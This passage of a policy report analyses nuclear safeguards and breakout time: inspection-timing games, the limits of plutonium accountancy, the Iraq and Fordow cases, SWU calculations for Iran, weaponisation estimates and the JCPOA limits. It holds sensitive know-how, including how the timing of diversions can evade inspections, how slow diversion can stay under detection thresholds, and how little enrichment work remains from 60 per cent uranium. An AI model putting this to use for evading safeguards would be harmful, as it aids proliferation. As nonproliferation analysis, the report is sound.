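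The assumption that the state fixes its date in advance is harder to accept. An operator will almost certainly notice inspectors in the building, and can wait for them to leave. Suppose the state tosses a coin to decide whether to start on 1 January or just after the visit. If the visit comes at time *T*, in years, the lag is *T* in the first case and 1 − *T* in the second, which averages six months for any *T*. Keeping the date secret is then no better than announcing a visit on 1 July. A secret date reduces the lag to 4.4 months only if the state cannot tell when the check happens, which is more plausible for a review of camera data in Vienna than for a visit.

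One way around this is to leave the number of visits open, so that a state that has just been inspected can't assume the inspectors will stay away. Avenhaus and Canty analysed a version in which both sides decide as the year goes on, but this freedom doesn't help an inspector who has only one visit to make.

Minimising the average lag may also be the wrong aim. Diamond's inspector never comes after 19 August, so a state that needs three months to convert its material can start on 20 August and be certain to finish. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between detecting a diversion as early as possible and detecting it within a critical time. If the critical time is three months, the inspector does better to choose at random between the end of March, the end of June and the end of September. If the state starts before October, one of those dates falls within the next three months, so it faces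 a one-in-three chance of detection before it finishes. If it starts later, the final stocktaking detects the diversion. For a material that takes weeks to convert, detection within a critical time seems closer to the purpose of safeguards.

A state may also take material more than once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends an older model to allow for this, with a reward for each undetected diversion and the highest reward when the state has enough for a bomb. The inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. This is useful because an inspector is unlikely to know how much a government values each diversion.

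### Plants that handle powders and liquids

In a plant that handles plutonium as powder or in solution, inspectors can visit at the right moment, measure everything they can reach, and still miss a loss of several bombs' worth. They compare the stock they find with what the records imply:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

This is rarely zero, because powder sticks to the inside of equipment, some plutonium leaves with the waste, and the amount that arrives in spent fuel is an estimate.

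Inspectors need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, with a standard error of σ for the whole material balance, they must set the threshold at 1.645σ to limit false alarms to 5 per cent. A real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ to trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. The smallest loss they can detect this reliably is about 3.29σ. To detect a loss of 8 kg, one significant quantity of plutonium, σ can be no more than 2.4 kg.

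Large plants fall far short of this requirement. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA expects an error of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants, which makes σ 80 kg at Rokkasho. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then about 263 kg, or 33 SQs. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant of this size. If someone removed 8 kg over the year, the test would raise an alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything. To meet the 2.4 kg requirement, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within 0.03 per cent.

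Shirley Johnson, who ran the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 or 0.8 per cent would leave the system far from the goal of detecting one SQ. The agency adopted a looser accounting goal based on what instruments could measure. Kuperman and colleagues correctly object that this fits the standard to the equipment, but keeping a target that no plant could meet would not have helped inspectors find missing plutonium either. It matters more whether other measures compensate for the looser goal. Johnson wanted short-notice random inspections for this purpose, and Kuperman and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that Rokkasho still did not have them.

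Two other Japanese plants, both at Tokai, show how long a discrepancy can last. Soon after a plutonium fuel plant opened there in 1988, material began to collect in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium. By 1994, about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure plutonium inside the gloveboxes with an instrument, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. So even if all 69 kg was stuck in the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out the loss of an SQ with 95 per cent confidence.

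The timeliness goal for detecting a diversion of this material is one month. The agency asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity (SQ).

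Between 1977 and 2003, 206 kg less plutonium came out of Tokai's older reprocessing plant than should have arrived there in spent fuel. Japan later attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg, more than seven SQs, and Kuperman and colleagues doubted that anyone could know the other figures so precisely. Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium went to a weapon, and Japan cooperated with inspectors, but a government that had diverted plutonium could have offered the same explanations.

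### Near-real-time accountancy

Near-real-time accountancy reduces the measurement error in each material balance by calculating balances more often, for example every week. If 8 tonnes of plutonium pass through a plant in a year, about 154 kg pass through in a week, and a 1 per cent error on that is only 1.5 kg. Miller showed in 1990 that weekly balances could, in principle, detect the abrupt loss of one SQ.

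But each balance also needs a figure for the material inside the plant. To measure it properly, operators have to stop work, clean out the equipment and measure what comes out, which takes about a week at a large plant. They can't do this every week, so they use instruments to estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant runs. At Rokkasho, one such system had an uncertainty of about 6 per cent for relatively pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium. On 100 kg of plutonium that would be 6 kg, already well above the 2.4 kg limit.

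Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, a plant has a 93 per cent chance of at least one in a year. To reduce this to 5 per cent, inspectors must raise the threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.1σ. Detecting 8 kg with 95 per cent probability then requires σ to be no more than 1.7 kg. Error in measuring the week's throughput accounts for 1.5 kg, so the error in measuring the plant's contents can be only about 0.7 kg. Inspectors could accept more false alarms instead, but Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many tend to ignore them or switch the system off.

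Slow diversion is even harder to detect. A state that takes 150 grams a week will not trigger any weekly test, so inspectors have to check the running total. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error for the year is about 11 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss would then be 37 kg, much less than 263 kg but more than four SQs. If the errors have a persistent cause, such as a badly calibrated tank, they add up and the total error goes back to 80 kg. Near-real-time accountancy therefore looks most useful against abrupt diversion, and its value against protracted diversion depends on how often operators can find and correct such biases.

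The best-known test of near-real-time accountancy was an accidental leak at the THORP reprocessing plant in north-west England. In 2001 the plant's operator and officials from Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had described the plant's system as fully operational. In 2005 the operator found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for about eight months. It had released 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Accountants had noticed an odd difference in the figures in March 2005, a month before staff found the leak.

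The accounts did give the first sign of trouble, before any of the safety detectors, several of which were broken. But 190 kg is nearly 24 SQs, and nobody was trying to hide it. After the accident the company said its accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time. That is hard to reconcile with what the company had said in 2001. Cameras and seals can cover some of the gap, but a reprocessing plant has far too many pipes, valves and tanks for them to monitor everything.

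### Iraq's crash programme, 1990–91

Iraq planned to exploit the wait between inspections, the simplest part of the detection lag. Its safeguarded fuel for the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, included roughly 14 kg of fresh uranium enriched to 80 per cent and 12 kg of lightly irradiated uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Together these contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than one SQ. Iraq also had fuel that was more heavily irradiated and would have been harder to process. IAEA inspectors came about every six months. The fresh fuel contained less than half an SQ, so the monthly timeliness goal did not apply to it.

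Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to extract the uranium and build a bomb by April 1991. The inspectors visited in November 1990 and accounted for all the fuel, because Iraq had not yet taken any. Engineers were installing chemical equipment for the extraction, and had largely finished when coalition aircraft bombed Tuwaitha in January 1991.

The next routine inspection after the November visit would have been due in about May. If Iraq had removed the fuel right after that visit and been fully prepared to process it, the IAEA's conversion times imply that it could have had metal components from the fresh fuel within weeks and from the irradiated fuel by February. Iraq was not that well prepared, and the April date was probably unrealistic because its engineers had not finished designing the weapon. But inspections would not have caused the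 plan to fail. The IAEA learned of it only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after Hussein Kamel, who had run the programme, defected.

Monthly visits, or a camera on the fuel store with a live link to Vienna, would have made the plan much riskier. The smaller SQ that Cochran wanted would have had a similar effect by putting the fresh fuel on the monthly schedule.

### The Fordow particles, 2023

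Inspectors were much faster at Fordow, Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent there in November 2022. During an unannounced inspection on 21 January 2023, inspectors noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. They took environmental samples the next day, and the laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent, not far below weapon-grade.

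The IAEA reported this to its Board on 28 February, 37 days after taking the samples. The median for environmental samples in 2019 was 139 days, so the agency can evidently process urgent samples several times faster than routine ones. Iran said the enrichment level might have fluctuated unintentionally when production at 60 per cent began in November, or when staff changed a feed cylinder. If the particles dated from the start of production, the Board learned of them about 14 weeks later.

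Inspectors can tell from a particle that uranium reached a certain enrichment, but they can tell little about how much there was. A brief fluctuation and a deliberate trial run might leave similar traces. Inspectors found no stock of uranium above 60 per cent, and at the end of May the IAEA reported that Iran's explanation was not inconsistent with the evidence and that it had no further questions for the time being. That was 129 days after the samples were taken, and interpreting the particles took about three-quarters of that time.

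## How breakout time is calculated and what it leaves out

The particles at Fordow caused alarm because Iran already had a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and going from there to weapon-grade takes very little further work. Breakout time expresses the remaining work as the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb, usually in its known plants. In a centrifuge programme, the estimate runs until the state has enough enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. It leaves out the time needed to turn the gas into metal and build a weapon.

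"Breakout" also has other meanings, which are not lengths of time that can be calculated from a plant's capacity. Simon Henderson of The Washington Institute, a think tank, notes that in law it refers to a state breaking out of its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can also mean reaching a nuclear weapons capability before diplomacy or force can prevent it.

### The inputs

Analysts start with the state's stock of uranium gas at each level of enrichment and usually ignore uranium in other chemical forms. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025), written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, left about 830 kg of Iran's enriched uranium out of its calculation. This uranium was in oxides, fuel and scrap, and was left out because Iran would have needed too long to turn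 it back into gas and had too little of it to change the result much.

The next input is the centrifuges' total capacity, measured in separative work units (SWU) a year. The number of machines is a poor guide to capacity. In February 2025 the first-generation IR-1 made up more than a third of Iran's installed centrifuges but provided only 11 per cent of their capacity.

The analyst also has to assume how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste, called tails. Leaving less saves uranium but takes more enrichment work, so a state with plenty of stock and little time would leave more. Set-up time is the time operators need to prepare the plant for its new task.

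In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration compares the stock, its enrichment level and the centrifuges to sliders. Negotiators can let a country keep more uranium and hold breakout time steady by allowing it fewer machines. The calculation that connects them is simple:

breakout time = set-up time + (separative work needed ÷ separative work the plants can do in a year)

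### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product that is richer in uranium-235 than the feed and a waste that is poorer in it. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) starts from the two balances this implies, one for the total mass of uranium and one for the uranium-235. Let *F*, *P* and *W* be the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and let *f*, *p* and *w* be the share of uranium-235 in each:

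*F* = *P* + *W*

*F* × *f* = *P* × *p* + *W* × *w*

Together these give the amount of feed that a given product requires:

*F* = *P* × (*p* − *w*) / (*f* − *w*)

The work follows from a further formula, which appears in SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*:

SWU = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *W* × *V*(*w*) − *F* × *V*(*f*)

*V*(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) × ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

The value function, *V*, measures how far a batch of uranium is from an even mixture. It is zero when half the uranium is uranium-235 and rises as the batch gets purer in either isotope. Natural uranium has a high value, 4.87 per kilogram, because it is more than 99 per cent uranium-238. Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the total value of what goes in.

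### Natural uranium and 60 per cent uranium compared

At 90 per cent enrichment, one significant quantity (SQ) is 27.8 kg of uranium. Suppose a state makes it from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. The feed required is:

*F* = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,060 kg

Now suppose the state starts from uranium enriched to 60 per cent and leaves waste at 20 per cent, which is still rich enough to use again:

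*F* = 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) ≈ 48.6 kg

The rest of the calculation for each case is as follows:

| | From natural uranium | From 60% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 6,060 kg | 48.6 kg |
| Waste | 6,030 kg | 20.8 kg |
| Value of the product | 49 | 49 |
| Plus value of the waste | 34,828 | 17 |
| Minus value of the feed | 29,517 | 4 |
| Separative work | about 5,360 SWU | about 62 SWU |
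| Time at 9,000 SWU a year | 7 months | 2.5 days |
| Time at 43,800 SWU a year | 45 days | 12 hours |

The lower capacity is roughly what Iran had running in 2015, and the higher one is Albright and colleagues' estimate for the machines enriching uranium in February 2025. The times do not include set-up.

Nearly all the work in the natural case goes into processing about six tonnes of uranium to extract 28 kg. A count of atoms shows why the later stages are so much shorter. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If the plant loses none of the 7, it has to remove all but one of the other 993 to reach about 90 per cent:

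| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 993 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 184 | 64% |
| 20% | 28 | 90% |
| 60% | 5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 100% |

The last column follows from the SWU formula with 0.3 per cent waste at every stage.

A stock of enriched uranium therefore represents enrichment work already done. Making the 48.6 kg of 60 per cent uranium in the second case from natural uranium would have taken about 6,100 SWU. The final step adds 62 SWU, and the leftover waste retains about 800 SWU, so the weapon-grade product embodies about 5,360 SWU, the same as in the first case. The state did most of this work before the final step, and in Iran's case it did so in declared plants that inspectors visited.

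Once a state has a stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, limiting its centrifuges does much less to lengthen breakout time. Halving the capacity of a plant of 9,000 SWU a year adds seven months to a breakout that starts from natural uranium, but only two and a half days to one that starts from 60 per cent. A plant with a tenth of that capacity could complete the breakout from 60 per cent in 25 days, so a hidden plant could be quite small. To lengthen breakout time appreciably, negotiators would have to get the enriched uranium diluted or shipped abroad.

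The calculated 12 hours is not a realistic forecast, because operators would need time to prepare the plant and might not use every machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week" in May 2025. Most of that week is probably an allowance for factors the SWU formula does not cover. An error of a few days in the set-up time hardly matters when enrichment takes months, but by 2025 it could double the estimate.

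### Why published estimates differ

Two estimates from 2015 show how much breakout time depends on the assumptions. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, published one in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The other comes from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks nuclear proliferation. Both were based on about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges and a stock of roughly eight tonnes of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 per cent.

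| | Heinonen | Wisconsin Project |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each IR-1 | 1 SWU a year | 0.79 SWU a year |
| Weapon-grade uranium for one bomb | About 27 kg | 20 kg, of which 4 kg is lost in processing |
| Work from natural uranium | 5,000 SWU | 4,000 SWU |
| Time from natural uranium | 6 to 7 months | 6.8 months |
| Time from the 3.5% stock | 3 months | 1.6 months |

The estimates for natural uranium agree by coincidence. The Wisconsin Project assumed that enrichment needed a fifth less work and that the centrifuges did about a fifth less work each year, so the two differences cancelled.

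They did not cancel for the enriched stock, where Heinonen's figure is almost twice as long. The size of the bomb and the output of the machines explain very little of the difference. The Wisconsin Project assumed waste at 1 per cent, which cut the work to about 955 SWU. Keeping that waste level but using Heinonen's larger quantity and faster machines gives 1.8 months. Lowering the waste to 0.3 per cent raises the time to about 2.6 months. Heinonen's fact sheet does not give a waste level for this case, but a low one plus a couple of weeks of set-up would produce his three months.

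The Wisconsin Project's choice looks better for a worst-case estimate. On the group's assumptions, Iran had enough 3.5 per cent enriched uranium for about seven bombs, so it could save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. A state with barely enough for one bomb would have to extract more of the uranium-235, which would lengthen its breakout time.

Analysts have similarly differed over how many bombs Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium could yield. Iran had 274.8 kg of it in February 2025. Albright and colleagues calculated that this would yield 174 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for seven bombs at 25 kg each. The IAEA's measure gives six, because one significant quantity at 60 per cent enrichment is 41.7 kg. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), published by the Wisconsin Project, assumes 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium for each bomb, which would take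 33.6 kg of the stock, so the February stock was enough for eight.

Lincy and Milhollin would have reached a higher figure with a less cautious assumption about the stock's enrichment. The IAEA describes the stock as enriched "up to" 60 per cent, so they assumed an average of 54 per cent. At a full 60 per cent, each bomb would take about 30 kg, and the February stock would have been enough for nine. Their published range also stops at eight bombs, although it is meant to describe the position on 17 May 2025. By then the stock had grown to 408.6 kg, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025), which is enough for twelve bombs at 33.6 kg each.

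The two groups also made different assumptions about which plants Iran would use. Lincy and Milhollin combined Natanz and Fordow, for a capacity of about 130 SWU a day. At that rate, the 768 SWU needed for eight bombs would take six days of continuous work, though they allowed up to two weeks. Albright and colleagues assumed that Fordow alone would enrich the 60 per cent uranium while Natanz worked through Iran's less enriched uranium. They estimated that Fordow could produce enough for seven bombs in a little over three weeks. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from where each group expected Iran to do the work, rather than from disagreement about how good Iran's centrifuges were.

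Centrifuge performance is also uncertain. The IR-1's output is fairly well known from more than a decade of IAEA reports, and the United States reportedly has some IR-1s to test, as Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) points out. The newer models have no such public record. Iran claims about 10 SWU a year for its IR-6, while Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6, which they inferred from the output Iran expected from some of these machines at Fordow in 2022. For the IR-2m, Henderson gives a range of 3 to 5 SWU a year. A plant using only IR-2m machines would take two-thirds longer to do the same enrichment work at the bottom of that range than at the top.

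Some machines are also installed but idle. In February 2025 the Iranian centrifuges that were enriching uranium could do about 43,800 SWU a year, but Albright and colleagues estimated about 58,800 for all installed machines. An estimate that uses the larger figure assumes that Iran could start the idle ones promptly and that they would work.

The Arms Control Association lists further judgements that can lengthen or shorten an estimate, including how quickly Iran could reconfigure its plants, how many machines would break and how fast it could add new ones. Albright and colleagues allowed two weeks to set up Natanz for breakout. They estimated that producing the first 25 kg at Fordow would take less than a week in total.

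It also matters how many bombs the state wants. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could have enough weapon-grade uranium for this many bombs, at 25 kg each, from all its stocks:

| Time after starting | Bombs' worth of weapon-grade uranium |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 week | 1 |
| 1 month | 10 |
| 2 months | 12 to 13 |
| 4 months | 17 |

Production slows down because the plants use the most enriched uranium first. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran would be very unlikely to break out for a single, untested bomb. In 2015, this was a good reason to consider the first-bomb figure too alarming, because on the Wisconsin Project's assumptions, enriching enough uranium for five bombs would have taken about eight months, compared with 1.6 months for one. This reason was much weaker by 2025, when Lincy and Milhollin estimated that enriching enough for five would take about a week.

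Analysts disagree over whether breakout requires further enrichment. Albright and colleagues wrote that Iran's "formal breakout timeline remains at zero", since a bomb-maker could use 60 per cent enriched uranium directly. Lincy and Milhollin accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the bomb would be heavier and Iran could make 90 per cent enriched uranium so quickly. If breakout time means the time needed to produce weapon-grade uranium, the figure for the same stock in early 2025 is under a week.

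All these estimates are closer to minimums than to predictions. Lincy and Milhollin call theirs a "minimum theoretical time", and Albright and colleagues describe theirs as credible worst cases.

Since June 2025, outsiders have lacked the data to calculate even a minimum breakout time for Iran. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plants that month, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) estimated that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. That September, for the first time in more than 15 years, the Institute published no breakout estimate. In June 2026, the IAEA still could not report the size, location or chemical form of Iran's enriched uranium, or the condition of its centrifuges, according to the Institute's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026).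 Anyone who estimates Iran's breakout time now has to guess both its enriched uranium stock and its enrichment capacity.

### From material to a weapon

Weaponisation time is the further time between having enough weapon-grade material and having a usable weapon. The shortest related official figure is the IAEA's conversion time of 7 to 10 days, which applies to material already in metal form. A breakout ends with uranium in gas form, which the IAEA includes among the compounds that take one to three weeks to convert. Like all IAEA conversion times, both figures assume that preparations are complete and exclude the time needed to assemble the weapon.

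Most estimates from governments and independent analysts are much longer. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a disagreement between American and Israeli intelligence before the June 2025 attacks. The Arms Control Association collected several earlier estimates. In May 2026 Reuters reported the latest American estimate, in a story The Straits Times published as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*.

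| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | From highly enriched metal to metal components | 7 to 10 days |
| IAEA | From highly enriched compounds to metal components | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Mossad, as reported by CSIS | Building a crude device | 15 days |
| US intelligence, as reported by CSIS | Assembling a deliverable weapon | At least 3 months |
| US intelligence before June 2025, as reported by The Straits Times | Making the uranium and building a bomb | 3 to 6 months |
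| Albright and colleagues | From a decision to an underground test or crude weapon | 6 months |
| US intelligence after June 2025, as reported by The Straits Times | Making the uranium and building a bomb | 9 months to 1 year |
| Former US officials, as reported by the Arms Control Association | Weaponisation | About 1 year |
| Israeli assessment of 2020, as reported by the Arms Control Association | Building a bomb after a decision to do so | About 2 years |
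| Albright and colleagues | Rebuilding the means to produce missile warheads in series | 2 years |

Breakout estimates differ partly because they assume different end points. A crude device that a state could explode underground is much easier to build than a warhead that has to fit on a missile and survive the flight. In 2022 The Jerusalem Post's *Iran could have 4 ‘crude’ nukes in 3 months* put the extra development time for a missile warhead at six months to two years. CSIS attributes the gap between Mossad's estimate of 15 days and the American estimate of three months to different assumptions, and says US analysts tend to measure the time to a weapon that Iran could deliver.

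The rest depends mainly on how much the state has already done. Its engineers can work on the other parts of the weapon while the centrifuges are running, so one cannot simply add weaponisation time to breakout time. A better approximation is:

time to a weapon = the longer of (time to make the material, time to prepare everything else) + time to convert the material and assemble the weapon

When Iran halted its crash weapons programme in 2003, the bottleneck was weapon-grade uranium. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran would have needed at least a few more years to accumulate enough of it, and could have used those years to finish the other preparations. By early 2025, Iran needed less than a week to produce enough, so the other preparations had become the bottleneck.

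If Iran had secretly completed those preparations, the total could have been as short as a few weeks. The IAEA's conversion times and Mossad's figure of 15 days apply to this case. If much of the work remained, six months or more was realistic. Outsiders had little evidence about which case was true. The IAEA concluded that Iran had a coordinated weapons programme until 2003, and documents that Israel obtained in 2018 suggest that Iran tried to preserve the expertise. In mid-2024 US intelligence stopped repeating its long-standing statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed for a testable device. CSIS reports that by February 2025 intelligence had apparently detected a team of Iranian scientists exploring a faster, cruder route to a weapon, but American analysts still did not think Iran was actively building one.

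On this evidence, months seem more likely than weeks. Mossad's figure may have been technically possible, but only if Iran had already done a good deal of work, and American intelligence had not concluded that it had. The IAEA's conversion times are planning assumptions for inspections, so they do not show how far Iran had got.

### The Reuters estimate of May 2026

Before the war of June 2025, US agencies thought Iran could probably both produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. After the attacks they lengthened the estimate to about nine months to a year. They had not changed it again by May 2026, although a second war had begun on 28 February and Israel had struck several more nuclear facilities. Reuters reported this, citing three unnamed people familiar with the assessments.

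The one-year estimate reported by Reuters includes the time to build a weapon as well as the time to produce the material for it, so it is not a breakout time. The Congressional Research Service confirms that such US timelines cover both enrichment and the remaining steps to a device suitable for a test explosion. i24NEWS's *Iran's nuclear timeline remains one year despite US-Israeli air campaign* nevertheless presented the Reuters story as being about Iran's "breakout" timeline. Anyone who remembered the earlier breakout estimate of a week would conclude that bombing had delayed Iran by about a year, but by US estimates the June 2025 attacks added about six months.

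Before those attacks, producing the material would have taken about a week, so nearly all of the three to six months must have been for building the weapon. The reported estimate does not show how much of the extra six months is for replacing centrifuges and how much is for restoring the means to build a bomb. The split would affect any decision about what to do next, because a delay caused mostly by lost centrifuges could shrink quickly if Iran has a small working plant and access to its 60 per cent uranium. Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* estimated that Iran could enrich that uranium to weapon-grade in weeks and process it in a few more.

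Reuters also reported a reason the true delay might be longer. David Albright said that Israel's killing of leading nuclear scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. But Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs to reach. The IAEA had not been able to confirm the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

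### Where to stop the clock

The main argument for ending a breakout estimate when a state has enough nuclear material for a weapon is that inspectors can measure the material. They can weigh cylinders of gas, test the enrichment and count centrifuges, and anyone can use those measurements to calculate a breakout time or check someone else's. But Lincy and Milhollin point out that engineers could make a weapon's non-nuclear parts on a laboratory scale, which would be hard to detect. Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* also acknowledges that the steps after enrichment are easier to hide. An estimate that included those steps would depend on intelligence about undiscovered workshops.

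Enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb is also easy to move, since 28 kg of the metal takes up only about a litre and a half. Before breakout is complete, other governments know which plants to inspect or attack, but afterwards they may be looking for a few containers in a large country. The coordinator writing in Defense One calls making the material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest, and says this is why it is watched so closely.

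That last argument was right when Iran needed months or years to enrich the uranium, but by 2025 building the weapon would have taken longer than enriching the uranium. As breakout time got shorter, it therefore became a poorer guide to how long a bomb would take. A fall from one year to six months might have brought a weapon about six months closer, but a fall from two weeks to one changed almost nothing if the state still needed half a year to prepare the rest of the weapon.

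The Arms Control Association also has broader objections to relying on breakout time. People confuse it with the time needed to build a weapon, which makes a bomb seem closer than it is and can encourage a government to attack because it believes it has no time for anything else. Scientific American made the same distinction in 2026, when it disputed President Trump's claim about how close Iran was to a bomb by listing the steps that would still have followed enrichment. Breakout time also measures a state's capacity without showing whether it intends to build a bomb. Iran's breakout time fell substantially in 2019 and 2020, yet the State Department judged in 2020 that Iran was not engaged in key weapons work and had not decided to build a bomb.

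The measure is still useful, because a government that wants to keep its options open can increase its stock without having decided anything, and other governments need to know how quickly it could act if it did decide. But the choice of end point can determine whether a warning counts as timely. Heinonen estimated in 2015 that, if Iran did not try to conceal a violation, the IAEA might take up to two weeks to detect it and its Board another week or two to act. That is too slow if breakout takes less than a week, but it leaves some time for a response if the end point is a complete weapon and reaching it takes three to six months.

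How much of that time other governments can use depends on how they respond. Sanctions, negotiations and threats can still influence a government that has the material but no weapon. Seizing the material or bombing a plant requires knowing where to go, and is most likely to succeed before the state has moved its uranium. Breakout time is therefore probably the right deadline for governments that rely on force, but those that rely on persuasion have longer.

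## The one-year target in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

American negotiators made breakout time the main measure of the nuclear deal they wanted with Iran. They aimed to lengthen it from two or three months to at least a year, and chose limits on centrifuges and uranium that would together achieve this. Iran concluded the resulting agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015. The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, and most of their expiry dates are counted from that day.

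### Why a year

In November 2013 Iran had about 7,150 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, another 196 kg enriched to nearly 20 per cent, and more than 10,000 working centrifuges. The Arms Control Association puts its breakout time then at two to three months, while *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal, puts it at one to two months. Under an interim agreement that month, Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted the gas it had already enriched to that level. The American estimate was still two to three months in mid-2015, according to Graham Allison and Gary Samore in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*.

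US officials believed a year would be long enough to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force. In the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Olli Heinonen and Simon Henderson expected that establishing almost any violation would take several months, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to agree on the facts before political leaders could persuade other countries. If that took four months, a twelve-month breakout time would leave eight months to respond, whereas a three-month breakout would already be complete.

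There was also a political reason for the target. Samore, formerly President Obama's arms control coordinator, said the administration needed a year "in order to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank, quoted him in a hostile analysis in February 2015, arguing that air strikes would need only a few weeks and that diplomacy was unlikely to stop Iran once it had started trying to build a bomb quickly. The first claim is fair, but the second is hard to test. It is also hard to find a technical reason for choosing twelve months over nine.

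### The limits

EEAS's *Annex I*, the nuclear annex to the deal as published by the European Union's diplomatic service, contains most of the limits that affected breakout time:

| Limit | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Advanced centrifuges for testing only, with no accumulation of enriched uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
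| At most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |
| No reprocessing, and no work on uranium or plutonium metal | 15 years |

Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, including roughly 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m. The deal required Iran to move some 13,000 of them into storage at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could remove an IR-1 from storage only to replace one that had failed.

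The deal let Iran keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow but not use them to enrich uranium. A centrifuge at Fordow counts the same in a breakout calculation as one at Natanz, but Fordow is inside a mountain, and a year's warning is less useful if the plant cannot be attacked.

The deal covered plutonium separately. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. It agreed to remove the reactor's core vessel, fill the openings with concrete, and rebuild the reactor to run on low-enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association says the new design would make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, while one significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium is 8 kg. Iran also had to send the spent fuel abroad for the life of the reactor. This left enriched uranium as the quicker route in Iran's known plants, so the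 one-year target applied to uranium.

The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges, according to FPRI. Iran insisted on keeping several thousand, so negotiators could reach a one-year breakout time only by limiting Iran to a very small stock of enriched uranium.

### Reproducing the year

The separative work formula gives a result close to the official figure. American officials reportedly assumed that an IR-1 does 0.9 to 1.0 separative work units (SWU) a year. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 machines can do 4,554 SWU a year.

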